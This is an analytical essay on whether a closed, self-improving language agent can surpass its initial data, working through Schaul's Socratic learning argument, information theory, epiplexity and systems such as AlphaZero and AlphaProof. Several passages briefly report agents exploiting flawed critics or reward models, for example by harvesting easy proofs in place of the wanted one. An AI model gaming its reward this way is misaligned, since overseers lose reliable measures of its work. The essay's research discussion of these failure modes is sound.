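# Can a Closed, Self-Improving Language Agent Outgrow Its Initial Data?

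## The claim and the argument for it

Socratic learning is a proposed form of machine learning in which a language agent, a program that reads and writes text, improves by learning from its own output inside a system that receives no outside information. Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind in London, named it and argues in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) that such an agent could come to perform "vastly beyond what is present in its initial data or knowledge". The only limits would be time and a slowly widening gap between what the system rewards and what people outside it want. Schaul also presented the argument at a workshop on language gamification at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The paper is a position paper with no experiments or theorems, and Schaul says he sets aside near-term feasibility.

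The question matters because developers have so far improved language models mostly with people's writing, labels and judgements of which answer is better. Schaul expects the supply of this material to grow only so far, and he sees a tipping point where a system drives most of its own further improvement. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) add in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that once a model is about as good as the people supervising it, it may no longer learn much from their feedback.

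### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The strengths are called weights, and training means changing them. Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If the token that really came next is x_t, the network's error, or loss, is

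−log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

which is small when the network gave the right token a high probability and large when it gave it a low one. An algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats over an enormous body of text. This is pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

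Pre-training produces a model that imitates text well. To make the model good at a task, developers then use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, something scores them, and an algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The training data now come from the model itself, so its current abilities affect what it learns from next.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which answers they prefer, and developers commonly train a second network, a reward model, to predict those preferences and supply the score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits mathematics and programming, a program supplies the score by checking whether the answer is right, for instance by running the code the model wrote. Much of the argument about Socratic learning concerns where the score comes from and how far one can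 trust it.

### The closed system and its observer

Schaul begins with a closed system, one with no inputs or outputs once it has started. The system contains an agent, which does have inputs and outputs and which changes over time. An observer outside the system decides what counts as good performance and measures it, either by watching the agent at work or by testing a copy of it. Because the system is closed, the results can't reach the agent. The agent therefore has to learn from a stand-in for the observer's measure, such as a loss, a reward function, a store of preference data or a critic. Schaul calls this stand-in a proxy; it is also called internal feedback.

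Schaul calls the system and its observer together an improvement process if the agent's performance keeps rising. Because the observer is part of the definition, the same system can improve according to one observer but not another. The process is self-improvement if the agent's outputs also influence what it later learns from. In self-play, the standard example, a program plays both sides of a game, and each finished game adds to its experience and shows who won. Self-improvement is recursive if the agent's outputs and inputs are compatible and some outputs come back as inputs. When both are language, Schaul calls the process Socratic learning. None of these definitions requires the agent to rewrite its own code, which he treats as a further step.

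The agent in a closed system can start with everything a model absorbs from the internet, and its designers can install any checkers and critics they like before closing the system. They cannot fix anything afterwards, which is why Schaul says that the need for aligned feedback puts a heavy burden on the set-up.

Other writers use these words differently, which makes results easy to misapply. Yang and colleagues call a model self-improving if the loop runs without continuous human supervision, even when it draws on teacher models or outside data. An agent that keeps fetching web pages can meet this definition, but it is not closed in Schaul's sense. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) defines closure more narrowly. It considers a loop closed to the extent that its training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from one family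 of models, with no independent signal of correctness. Self-play and formal proof are not closed in this narrower sense, although both can run inside a system that is closed in Schaul's. A proof that loops of the narrower kind degrade would therefore not apply to Schaul's main example.

Schaul chooses language because people do so much of their thinking in it, it combines concrete and abstract ideas in a single medium, and new languages can develop within it, as mathematical notation and programming languages did. He asks the reader to imagine a circle of philosophers, perhaps starting with Socrates and his disciples, who deliberate undisturbed for thousands of years, and to consider what knowledge and wisdom they would have produced by now. He gives the circle a spokesperson whom the observer can question, so that the example fits his definitions.

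This picture is easiest to believe for logic, mathematics and perhaps ethics, which don't depend on observing the world. But it relies on philosophers' existing ability to tell better arguments from worse ones, and on their being contrary enough to keep the conversation from settling down. An artificial agent would need to get both traits from somewhere, and Schaul's conditions on feedback and coverage address this need.

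### The search for one proof

Schaul's worked example is a system that looks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The observer's measure is a yes or a no: has the agent found a proof? The agent reads and writes mathematical statements and proofs. Sealed in with it are:

- a proof verifier such as Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments that a computer can check;
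- a collection C of theorems and conjectures;
- a reward of +1 for each new verified proof of a statement in C;
- a collection L of lemmas, or intermediate results, which is empty at the start.

The verifier is an exact checker that applies fixed rules rather than learned judgement. Lean's kernel, a small piece of its code, starts from basic logical axioms and checks that an argument has no gaps, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

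The agent tries to prove statements in C and earns a point only when it succeeds. It can also formulate its own statements and add them to L. Schaul suggests that it may learn over time to break hard theorems into smaller ones and write reusable lemmas, so that it proves a growing share of C. Eventually the verified mathematics includes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the observer stops the system.

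He cautions that mathematics is not fully representative of Socratic learning, because having a verifier solves most of the feedback problem. A system meant to become good at history or legal argument would have no such verifier.

Some of the difficulty remains even in the mathematical case. The verifier guarantees that every rewarded proof is valid, but the reward depends on how many proofs the agent finds, while the observer wants one in particular. An agent could keep earning reward by proving easy statements and never get near the hard one. Taken literally, the rule also rewards a second proof of a theorem the agent has already proved, and it doesn't directly reward a useful lemma. So the step from "proves more and more of C" to "proves the Riemann hypothesis" depends on the agent exploring in the right places, which an exact verifier does not ensure.

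When Schaul wrote, nobody knew whether a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis existed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It was written as about 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The next day the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked the proof separately and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

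Schaul had to assume in his example that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists and that a verifier of the kind he named can check it. Both are now established. But a closed system did not find the proof, because a human expert steered the search, which Schaul's definition rules out. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge directed the work, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to another where he saw a chance to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion towards the end. In a note that Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes, he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

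The episode also shows how much depends on the choice of observer. Schaul's observer would have been satisfied as soon as the verifier accepted the proof, but this did not satisfy mathematicians who want to understand the argument. The 22 November draft of Rubinstein's guide for human readers ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

### The argument in numbered steps

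Schaul does not set his reasoning out as a formal argument. Put in that form, it runs roughly like this:

1. The agent receives feedback that is informative enough to learn from and that stays in line with the observer's measure.
2. The data that the agent generates cover, and go on covering, everything the observer cares about.
3. The agent has enough capacity and computing resources.
4. Reinforcement learning works at scale, so an agent that has all of this will in time master the capability in question.
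5. A closed system that works in language can provide the feedback and the coverage.
6. Therefore a closed language agent can improve far beyond its initial data, limited only by time and by gradual misalignment.

Schaul's main worry about feedback is a badly designed critic or reward function that the agent learns to exploit. He points out that reinforcement learning's reputed ability to correct itself does not help here, because the agent can use feedback only to correct its behaviour, not to correct the feedback itself. The feedback also has to be efficient. If it is too sparse, noisy or late, the agent will not learn within the lifetime of the system.

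Coverage is a separate requirement because even good feedback only ranks what the agent tries. A critic that never ranks a worse answer above a better one still can't reward a better answer that the agent never produces. Schaul therefore wants the system to seek out variety from within, especially since it usually can't see the observer's test tasks.

The third and fourth steps rest on past results in reinforcement learning. Schaul cites programs for backgammon, Atari games, Go, chess, StarCraft II and olympiad mathematics, in which fairly simple methods, given enough experience and computing power, solved problems that had seemed out of reach. He thinks that for a well-defined problem, the details affect how fast learning goes, but the eventual outcome "seems a foregone conclusion".

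### Necessary, sufficient, or true by definition

Schaul introduces feedback, coverage and scale as "necessary" conditions, meaning that an agent cannot do without them. But he writes in the abstract that an agent can master any desired capability as long as all three hold, and later that once feedback and coverage are in place, only the resources applied limit the improvement. Here he is making the much stronger claim that the conditions are jointly *sufficient*.

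The fourth step has to close this gap, but the evidence for it comes mostly from cases where good feedback was easy to provide. In the games Schaul lists, the rules or the game program supplied the score, and in mathematics a proof checker could do so. These cases are much weaker evidence about an agent whose feedback is only roughly right. Schaul adds in a footnote that learning must also be efficient enough to benefit from scale without levelling off. He notes that some systems reach mastery from nothing, while language models start with broad competence but may be less efficient at learning beyond it. An agent with good feedback, broad data and plenty of hardware could therefore still get stuck because its learning method is poor.

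One could reply that such an agent lacked *sufficient* capacity or *sufficiently* informative feedback, but one could say the same whenever a closed agent stalled. If "sufficient" means "enough to master the capability", then the claim is that an agent with everything it needs to master a capability can master it, which is true but which no experiment could count against.

To turn the claim into a prediction, someone would have to set thresholds in advance, such as how often the internal score must agree with the observer and over what range of tasks the agent must generate data. Schaul gives none, so I think his conditional is best read as close to true by definition.

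The argument can still be useful as a checklist. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They call the conditions the field's "implicit design checklist" and read the experimental literature as a long study of what happens when feedback or coverage fails. Separating the two helps because a better critic will not fix a lack of variety. Still, it is easy to file every failure under one heading or the other, which is also what one would expect of a near-tautology. A blog post, *What the Heck is Tom Schaul's SOCRATIC LEARNING Even Talking About?*, makes the similar complaint that anyone who could tell whether a model was developing in the right direction could simply keep iterating without the framework. The post is mostly mockery and carries little weight as a source, but I think it is right that the problems Schaul leaves open are the hard part.

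### Can a closed system meet the conditions?

The remaining step, the fifth, is that a closed system can supply the feedback and the coverage. Schaul is more cautious about this step than his abstract suggests. On coverage, he finds it fairly easy to imagine a broadly trained model producing an endless stream of new text, but thinks it may be very hard to keep that text from narrowing or drifting as the model learns from it. He proposes addressing this with a large collection of "language games", exchanges with set rules and a score at the end.

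He says no current way of training language models provides good enough feedback for Socratic learning. Predicting the next token ties a model to real text, but it is a poor match for what people want from the model and cannot take it beyond the training data. Human preferences match what people want by definition, but collecting them means opening the system. A reward model trained on past preferences can be part of the closed system, but the agent may learn to exploit it, and it is unreliable on text unlike its training data. As the agent improves, its output is likely to become less like that data.

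Schaul's list does not include verifiable rewards, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* now describes as one of two prominent kinds of reinforcement learning for these models. They fit his mathematical example well and share its limits. Chen and colleagues find that self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse where it cannot. *SCOPE* (2026) presents what it claims is the first method for self-play without outside data on open-ended tasks such as research questions and writing, since earlier self-play needed verifiable answers. Its quality checks and length penalty each block a different way for the model to score well without doing the task well. The method is a step towards the feedback Schaul asks for, but its designers had to build in those safeguards, and a sealed system would be limited to the safeguards it had at the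 start.

Schaul deliberately leaves out scale when he discusses the limits of Socratic learning. He reasons that any shortage of computing power or memory is temporary if both keep growing exponentially, and that the idealised case may still teach us something if they do not. That is a reasonable way to study what is possible in principle, but he gives no estimate of how much computation the process would need, so "limited only by time" could mean a few years or longer than anyone could wait.

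## What it means to go beyond the initial data

Schaul claims that a closed agent can learn to perform far beyond what is "present" in its initial data or knowledge, but he does not define "present". A pupil who has learned the rules of arithmetic has everything needed to work out that the square root of 7,921 is 89, but may not know the answer yet. Whether the answer was already present in the pupil's knowledge depends on the definition of "present", as does much of the dispute about closed learning.

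Going beyond the initial data could mean at least four things:

- The system comes to hold more information about the outside world, in the technical sense that the mathematician Claude Shannon gave the word in 1948.
- The system learns new contingent facts. These are facts that could have been otherwise and that do not follow from anything the system already holds, such as the winner of an election that took place after the system closed.
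- The system gains derivable knowledge, meaning conclusions that follow from what it already holds but that it had not yet worked out, such as a theorem nobody had proved.
- The agent performs better on the observer's tasks.

Schaul's circle of philosophers could gain plenty of derivable knowledge, but they would never find out that Jupiter has moons.

An agent can derive some facts about the world, as well as mathematics, from its initial data. Suppose the data include a letter showing that a merchant was in Lisbon on 3 May and a ship's log showing that his brother was there on the same day. The agent can derive that the brothers were in the same city that day, a fact that appears in neither document. A model trained on much of the internet probably holds a very large number of such unnoticed connections.

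### The data processing inequality

The entropy of an unknown quantity X, written H(X), measures how uncertain X is. It is the average of log₂ 1/p(x) over the possible values of X, where p(x) is the probability of the value x. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. If someone who knows Y is left with an uncertainty of H(X|Y) about X, then the mutual information between X and Y is

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

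Now suppose that Y depends on X, and that someone makes Z out of Y without consulting X again. The usual notation for this is X → Y → Z. The data processing inequality is the theorem that in every such case

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Sharpening a blurred photograph of a number plate may make the plate easier to read, but it cannot add information about the plate that the photograph did not contain.

The proof is short. One can split the information that Y and Z together carry about X in two ways:

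I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

Since Z depends on X only through Y, the term I(X;Z|Y) is zero. Mutual information is never negative, so I(X;Y) is at least as large as I(X;Z).

To apply this to a closed system, let W be the world outside, D everything in the system at the moment it closes, and Z the contents of the system at any later time. Then W → D → Z, and the system can never hold more information about W than D did. Random numbers generated inside the system make its output less predictable, but they add no information about W because they have no connection with it. W can stand for anything outside, including what the observer wants, which matters for alignment.

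There is a similar result that does not involve probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant. One can always describe the output by giving x and f and leaving the reader to run the computation. So if a closed system follows fixed rules, a description of its initial state, its rules and its running time is also a complete description of everything it will contain at that time, including any mathematics it has discovered.

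### The objection that a closed loop learns nothing

These results support a very general objection to Schaul's claim. In its strongest form it goes like this:

1. Everything a closed system produces comes from its initial contents, its rules and perhaps some random numbers unconnected with the world.
2. By the data processing inequality, nothing it produces can carry more information about the world than its initial contents did.
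3. By the result on Kolmogorov complexity, its output holds hardly any new information of other kinds either, apart from random noise.
4. To learn something new is to gain information.
5. Therefore a closed system learns nothing new, however long it runs.

The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so a better algorithm, a bigger model or more time would not change it.

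The computer scientist Hector Zenil took this position in the first version (January 2026) of *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, where a corollary called "Information-Theoretic Stagnation" concludes from the inequality that a closed loop generates no new knowledge. The worry is older than language models. In *Two Puzzles About Computation* (2014), Abramsky recalls an eminent physicist who demanded to know how computing could increase information when Shannon's theory forbids it. Abramsky says he had no very convincing answer at the time.

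The first three steps are correct, so the argument depends on the fourth. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same reasoning would apply to AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess using only the rules and a simple learning algorithm. The rules and the algorithm can both be described briefly, so by the measures above AlphaZero learned almost nothing. The paper takes this as a sign that the measures miss something, which seems right.

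In the later text of his paper, Zenil remains sceptical about self-improving language models but no longer relies on the inequality, in effect giving up the fourth step. He treats the inequality as an upper limit that applies equally to a language model, a theorem prover and a program that searches for causes, provided they all work from the same evidence. It therefore can't show which of them will find something useful in the time available.

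### A coin and a large number

Suppose the observer tests a copy of the agent on two tasks. In one, the agent must name the result of a fair coin that somebody outside has just tossed. In the other, it must factor a large number that is the product of two primes.

Nothing in the system is connected to the coin, so the mutual information between the coin and the agent's answer is zero. Any strategy will be right half the time, however long the agent thinks.

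The number is different. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the agent knows that the smaller prime is one of 1,024 equally likely candidates. If it guesses immediately, its chance of being right is 1 in 1,024. If it first tries dividing the number by b of the candidates, its chance rises to (b + 1)/1,024, which is just over 50% after 512 divisions and 100% after 1,023.

Yet factoring the number adds no Shannon information either. A number has only one set of prime factors, so anyone who has the number already has complete information about them in Shannon's sense. Thinking leaves the agent's information unchanged in both tasks, at zero for the coin and at its maximum for the factors, but it improves the success rate only in factoring, where the rate climbs to 100%. The amount of Shannon information the agent gains therefore can't explain this difference.

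*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* uses a similar example to measure what does change. An item sits at one of n equally likely places in a list, and a learner has time to inspect only b of them. The list as a whole fixes the item's position completely, but what the learner has found out after b inspections is on average

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b) bits

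With 1,024 places, this is 0 bits before the search starts, 5.5 bits after 512 inspections and the full 10 bits after 1,023. The paper uses the term "accessible information" for the most that any procedure could extract within a given budget. More computation can increase the accessible information, but never above the limit that the inequality sets.

The agent can also learn to factor better, which is closer to what Schaul has in mind than a single long calculation. To factor 8,051, an agent could try the primes in order and succeed at the twenty-third, 83. An agent that knows some algebra might instead notice that a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b) and look for a square slightly above 8,051. The first is 90² = 8,100, which exceeds 8,051 by 49, or 7², so the factors are 90 − 7 = 83 and 90 + 7 = 97. This shortcut is fast only when the two factors are close together, but an agent could discover it without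 outside help and reuse it on other numbers. It could also check each answer by multiplying, whereas nothing inside the system can show whether it named the coin correctly.

Many real tasks fall between these two. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and the initial data include a long record of its tosses. An agent that has never studied the record might be right only half the time. Once it has counted the heads, it will always say "heads" and be right 70% of the time, and further thought will not improve on that. Computation can raise an agent's performance on questions about the world, but only as far as its evidence allows.

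### How deduction can be informative

Philosophers have a version of the same problem about deduction. In the theory of information that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap developed for logic, a statement is more informative the more possibilities it excludes. A tautology, a statement that is true whatever happens, excludes none and so carries no information. *Semantic information and artificial intelligence* (de Araújo, 2014) describes the problem this creates. A deduction is valid only if its premises together imply its conclusion, so for any valid deduction, the statement "if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion" is a tautology. It seems to follow that no valid deduction can be informative, including any proof in mathematics.

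Jaakko Hintikka named this "the scandal of deduction" in 1970. According to *A quantitative approach to semantic informativity* (2014), he answered it by distinguishing surface information from depth information. Roughly, depth information is what a statement conveys to someone who has worked out all its consequences, and surface information is what it conveys after a limited amount of work. A deduction can increase surface information without changing depth information.

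D'Agostino and Floridi argue in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* that the problem arises even in propositional logic, the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". They observe that two facts about computation fit badly with the view that deduction adds no information. In first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some", no procedure can determine the validity of every argument. In propositional logic, such procedures exist, but they probably take impractically long on some arguments. If a conclusion were already plain in the premises, it would be hard to explain why finding it can take so much work.

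A well-known puzzle shows that it can take work to see what the given facts imply. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, whether or not Anne is married. If she is married, she is looking at George, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Many people answer that they can't tell, because they aren't told whether Anne is married.

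The solver has to try two suppositions about Anne that are not among the premises. D'Agostino and Floridi call such suppositions "virtual information" and attribute most of the computation that logic requires to them. Their most basic system does not allow them, and a computer can check any argument in that system in time proportional to the square of the argument's length. Stronger systems allow suppositions within suppositions, to greater and greater depth. The puzzle about Anne needs a depth of one. *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) states that everything provable with k nested suppositions is also provable with more than k, and that the systems approach ordinary logic as k grows without limit.

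The puzzle also shows the difference between derivable knowledge and contingent facts. A closed agent can work out that the answer is yes, but not whether Anne is married.

In *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013), D'Agostino describes deduction as "an informative, albeit non-empirical, activity". He treats the perfect reasoner of standard theory as an ideal that real reasoners approach as their computing resources grow. This account suits closed learning well but covers only part of it. Most mathematics needs statements about relations between objects, and according to *A quantitative approach to semantic informativity*, the approach of D'Agostino and Floridi extends at best to logics whose statements describe only single objects.

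In Abramsky's more general account, someone who has a program and its input knows the output implicitly, and running the program makes that knowledge explicit, for instance as a written number. He thinks it is not enough to point out that the computation is difficult, because one first has to say what it achieves. Part of his answer is that the input may contain a huge amount that nobody needs, and the result is often valuable because the computation has discarded it. He also notes that which direction counts as progress depends on the user, since one person wants to get from 3 × 5 to 15 and another from 15 to 3 × 5. He presents these as open puzzles and says that no established theory settles them.

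### Structure and noise for a limited learner

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes the limits of the learner into account. They call it epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity.

Imagine sending someone a set of data X in two parts. The first is a program P that assigns probabilities to possible data, and its length is |P| bits. The second is whatever else the recipient needs to reconstruct the exact data, which takes about log₂ 1/P(X) bits. A program that predicts the data well makes the second part short, but such a program may itself be long. Now allow only programs that run within a time limit T, and let P\* be the one that makes the expected total

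|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

as small as possible, where E means the average over the data that might occur. The epiplexity of the data is the length of this best program, S_T(X) = |P\*|. The remaining cost, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures structure that a learner with that much computing time can extract and perhaps reuse, while time-bounded entropy measures whatever still looks like noise to such a learner.

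A string of random bits has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since no program can do better than assign every string the same probability. The sequence 010101… scores low on both, because a very short program predicts all of it. Data with a lot of epiplexity lie in between, with patterns that improve prediction enough to justify a long program.

Both quantities depend on T, so computation can change them even when Shannon information stays the same. The clearest case is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from a truly random one. If a 256-bit seed produces a million-bit output, the output has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, because the seed determines all of it. But to a learner that can't search through the possible seeds, the output looks like almost a million bits of noise. Finzi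 and colleagues prove a general form of this, on the usual assumption in cryptography that such generators exist. They also prove that the output has almost no epiplexity. A fixed computation can therefore create a lot of new information for a limited observer, but here almost all of it is noise, from which the observer can learn almost nothing.

### The one-way permutation

Another of their theorems concerns a one-way permutation, a function f that shuffles the strings of n bits so that each output comes from exactly one input. Computing f is easy, but a fast program given only the output has a negligible chance of finding the input. "Fast" means that the program runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Similarly, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is believed to be hard. Nobody has proved that factoring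 is hard, or that any one-way permutation exists.

Let X be a random string and let Y = f(X). In Shannon's theory it makes no difference whether one learns X first and then Y or the other way round, because each determines the other. For fast programs, Finzi and colleagues prove that the order does matter:

H_poly(X|Y) + H_poly(Y) > H_poly(Y|X) + H_poly(X) + c log n

for every constant c, once n is large enough. The subscript means that only polynomial-time programs count.

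Since f only permutes the strings, X and Y are each uniformly random, and H_poly(X) and H_poly(Y) are equal up to a constant. Predicting Y from X is easy because one can compute f, so H_poly(Y|X) is at most a constant. H_poly(X|Y) measures how hard it is to predict X from Y. Any program that predicted X well could also be used to invert f, and by assumption no fast program can do that more than a negligible fraction of the time. A standard inequality then shows that H_poly(X|Y) is more than c log n bits.

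This theorem makes the contrast between multiplying and factoring precise. It can be easy to predict one string from another but hard to predict the second from the first, and ordinary information theory does not measure this difference. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference to explain how a model might set itself problems that are easier to pose and check than to solve.

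But the theorem shows a gap in time-bounded entropy, not in epiplexity. Its proof works because no fast learner can master the backward direction. A closed agent that set itself such problems would have an endless supply of hard problems but would never get better at them. To improve, it needs problems that are hard at first and become easier with practice, and the theorem does not show that such problems exist.

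Their only theorem about high epiplexity is modest. Again assuming that one-way functions exist, they prove that some data have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the data. If it grew only that fast, squaring the length would only double the epiplexity. The proof is indirect, so it gives no example. They suspect, but have not proved, that there is no fixed limit on how far the epiplexity of data can exceed the length of the program that generated them, which would be much more promising for closed learning.

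### Experiments with simple rules

Experiments provide evidence that computation can create learnable structure. In the simplest, Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are either on or off, and one of 256 possible rules determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

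Under rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the models soon predicted the result as well as possible and had little to learn. Under rule 30, which is chaotic, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly throughout training, and the measured epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short and take the same computation to run. So a very simple program can generate data with a lot to learn from, but spending more computation on generating data does not guarantee such data.

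The models probably had to learn a set of shortcuts for rule 54. The rule produces patterns that travel along the row and interact when they collide, and a model without enough computation to simulate every step can make predictions by tracking these patterns. When the researchers gave a model enough computation to carry out the steps one by one, the measured epiplexity suddenly fell, because a short program that applied the rule repeatedly was now enough. Some of the structure that a learner finds therefore only compensates for its limited computation. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be rare with natural data.

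They also tested whether a model trained to imitate data can learn to do something that the process that produced the data never did. A crime writer can choose the murderer before writing the first page, but a reader has to work out the name from the clues. In the experiment, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another, and the researchers hid part of the table from the model. The model learned to use the part it could see and to estimate the rest from the sequence. The program had the whole table, so it never had to estimate anything. Measured epiplexity was higher when the researchers hid part of the table than when they hid all or none of it.

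A chess experiment comes closest to measuring task performance. The researchers trained models on game records from the website Lichess. Some models saw the moves followed by the final position, and others saw the same games with the final position first. The second arrangement is harder to predict, since the model has to infer how the players reached the position, and it had higher measured epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the two groups did about equally well at chess puzzles, but seeing the position first had made models much better at judging which side was ahead.

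These measurements are estimates. One method adds up the gaps between the model's loss at each training step and its final loss, on the idea that a long, steady fall means the model is absorbing a lot. Finzi and colleagues say this method is not rigorous. Their more careful method typically gives values several times smaller, although the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order.

A larger gap remains between these experiments and Schaul's claim. In each experiment, a model learned from data that a fixed source produced, and its own output never became its training data. The experiments show that a fixed computation can produce something worth learning, but not that a model can keep producing such data for itself. High epiplexity also does not mean that the structure is useful. A model might learn everything about rule 54 and be no better at history, and Finzi and colleagues stress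 that their measure guarantees nothing about any particular task.

### Which senses the claim can satisfy

Once a system is closed, it cannot gain Shannon information about the world or learn new contingent facts. It may guess some correctly, but it cannot determine which guesses are correct.

As Abramsky notes, information can increase in one part of a system even if the total cannot. For example, designers could seal a library inside the system that the agent has not read, and the agent could learn contingent facts from it for years. It would then go beyond its own initial data in all four senses, but only by learning what the system already contained. A fair test of Schaul's claim would therefore count the library as part of the initial data.

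Derivable knowledge can grow inside a closed system, and a system that starts with a large share of human writing has no obvious point at which it would run out of things to derive. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor refuted from a given set of axioms, and when a search for a proof has not succeeded, there is often no way to tell whether it is worth continuing.

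Schaul's claim is about performance, so it can be true without any increase in Shannon information. How far performance can rise depends on what the observer asks for. In his abstract, Schaul writes of "any desired capability", which is too broad if naming the results of distant coin tosses counts as a capability. He could reply that a closed system cannot generate useful data about such tosses, so his coverage condition already excludes them. That reply saves the claim by narrowing it to tasks whose answers depend on what the system already contains.

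That restriction matters little to an observer who cares about mathematics, programming or chess. In medicine, a closed agent might find connections between published trials that no doctor has noticed, but it could not find out whether an untested drug works if the existing evidence leaves the question open. For an observer who wants advice on current law, the agent's answers would become less reliable each time the law changed, however well the agent had learned to reason.

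## Learning with an exact checker

Chess and mathematics are among the domains most favourable to Schaul's claim, because an exact checker can supply the feedback. Several systems learn this way, but they support the claim to very different degrees because they started with very different amounts of human knowledge.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is the best-known case. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described it in *Science* in 2018. It started with the rules of a game, a neural network with random weights and a search procedure, but no human games or advice about good moves.

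Given a position, the network produces a probability p(a) for each legal move a, and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the search procedure ran 800 simulations, mostly along lines of play that the network favoured, and turned what it found into an improved set of probabilities π(a). AlphaZero played on against itself until the rules ended the game and then recorded the result z. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training reduced

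(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

The first term moves the network's estimate closer to the actual outcome, and the second moves its initial rating of each option closer to the rating produced by search.

The loop works because the network plays better with search than without it. The network learns to produce directly what it previously needed a search to find, and the next search uses this improved network. Mistaken estimates can persist for a while, but the rules determine the result of every finished game, regardless of what the network predicted.

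AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, playing 44 million games against itself on about 5,000 specialised chips. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, then the leading chess program. In a 1,000-game match between the two, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. After separate training on shogi, or Japanese chess, it won 91% of its games against the champion program Elmo.

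This closely fits Schaul's definition of self-improvement. The match against Stockfish was the observer's test, and its results were not used in training. AlphaZero also clearly went beyond its initial data, which contained no chess games. But a language agent would have to do much that a chess agent does not. The rules of chess determine every legal move and the result of every finished game, and the agent always has an opponent of its own strength, so its practice gets harder as it improves.

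### An agent that writes its own conjectures

Mathematics provides no such opponent, so a system that learns it alone has to find statements that are neither trivial nor too hard for it to prove. *Learning Formal Mathematics from Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), by Gabriel Poesia, David Broman, Nick Haber and Noah Goodman, describes an agent that looks for such statements. Schaul cites the paper for comparison with his imagined search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

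Their system starts with a proof checker, a network with random weights, and the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. In each round, the network writes conjectures piece by piece, and a program allows only pieces that keep the statement well formed. The agent then uses the same network to guide its search for proofs. Even a failed search derives some statements, so the agent picks some of these, treats them as if they had been the goal, and learns from their proofs. It also rates the difficulty of each conjecture it has proved by how low a probability the network assigned to the proof, and trains itself to propose conjectures that are hard but still provable.

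In all three fields the conjectures became harder and the agent became better at proving them. It also became better at proving elementary theorems that people had written, from a logic textbook and a teaching game about the natural numbers. The experiment shows that the loop can start from bare axioms, but not that it can reach research mathematics. The agent also had no way to tell whether a hard theorem was interesting.

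### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, went much further, but it also started with much more data. Its network first trained on a large body of code and mathematical text, then on human-written Lean proofs. A separate language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, including different versions of the same problem. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove these statements with a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's. Lean checked the attempts, and each success became training data.

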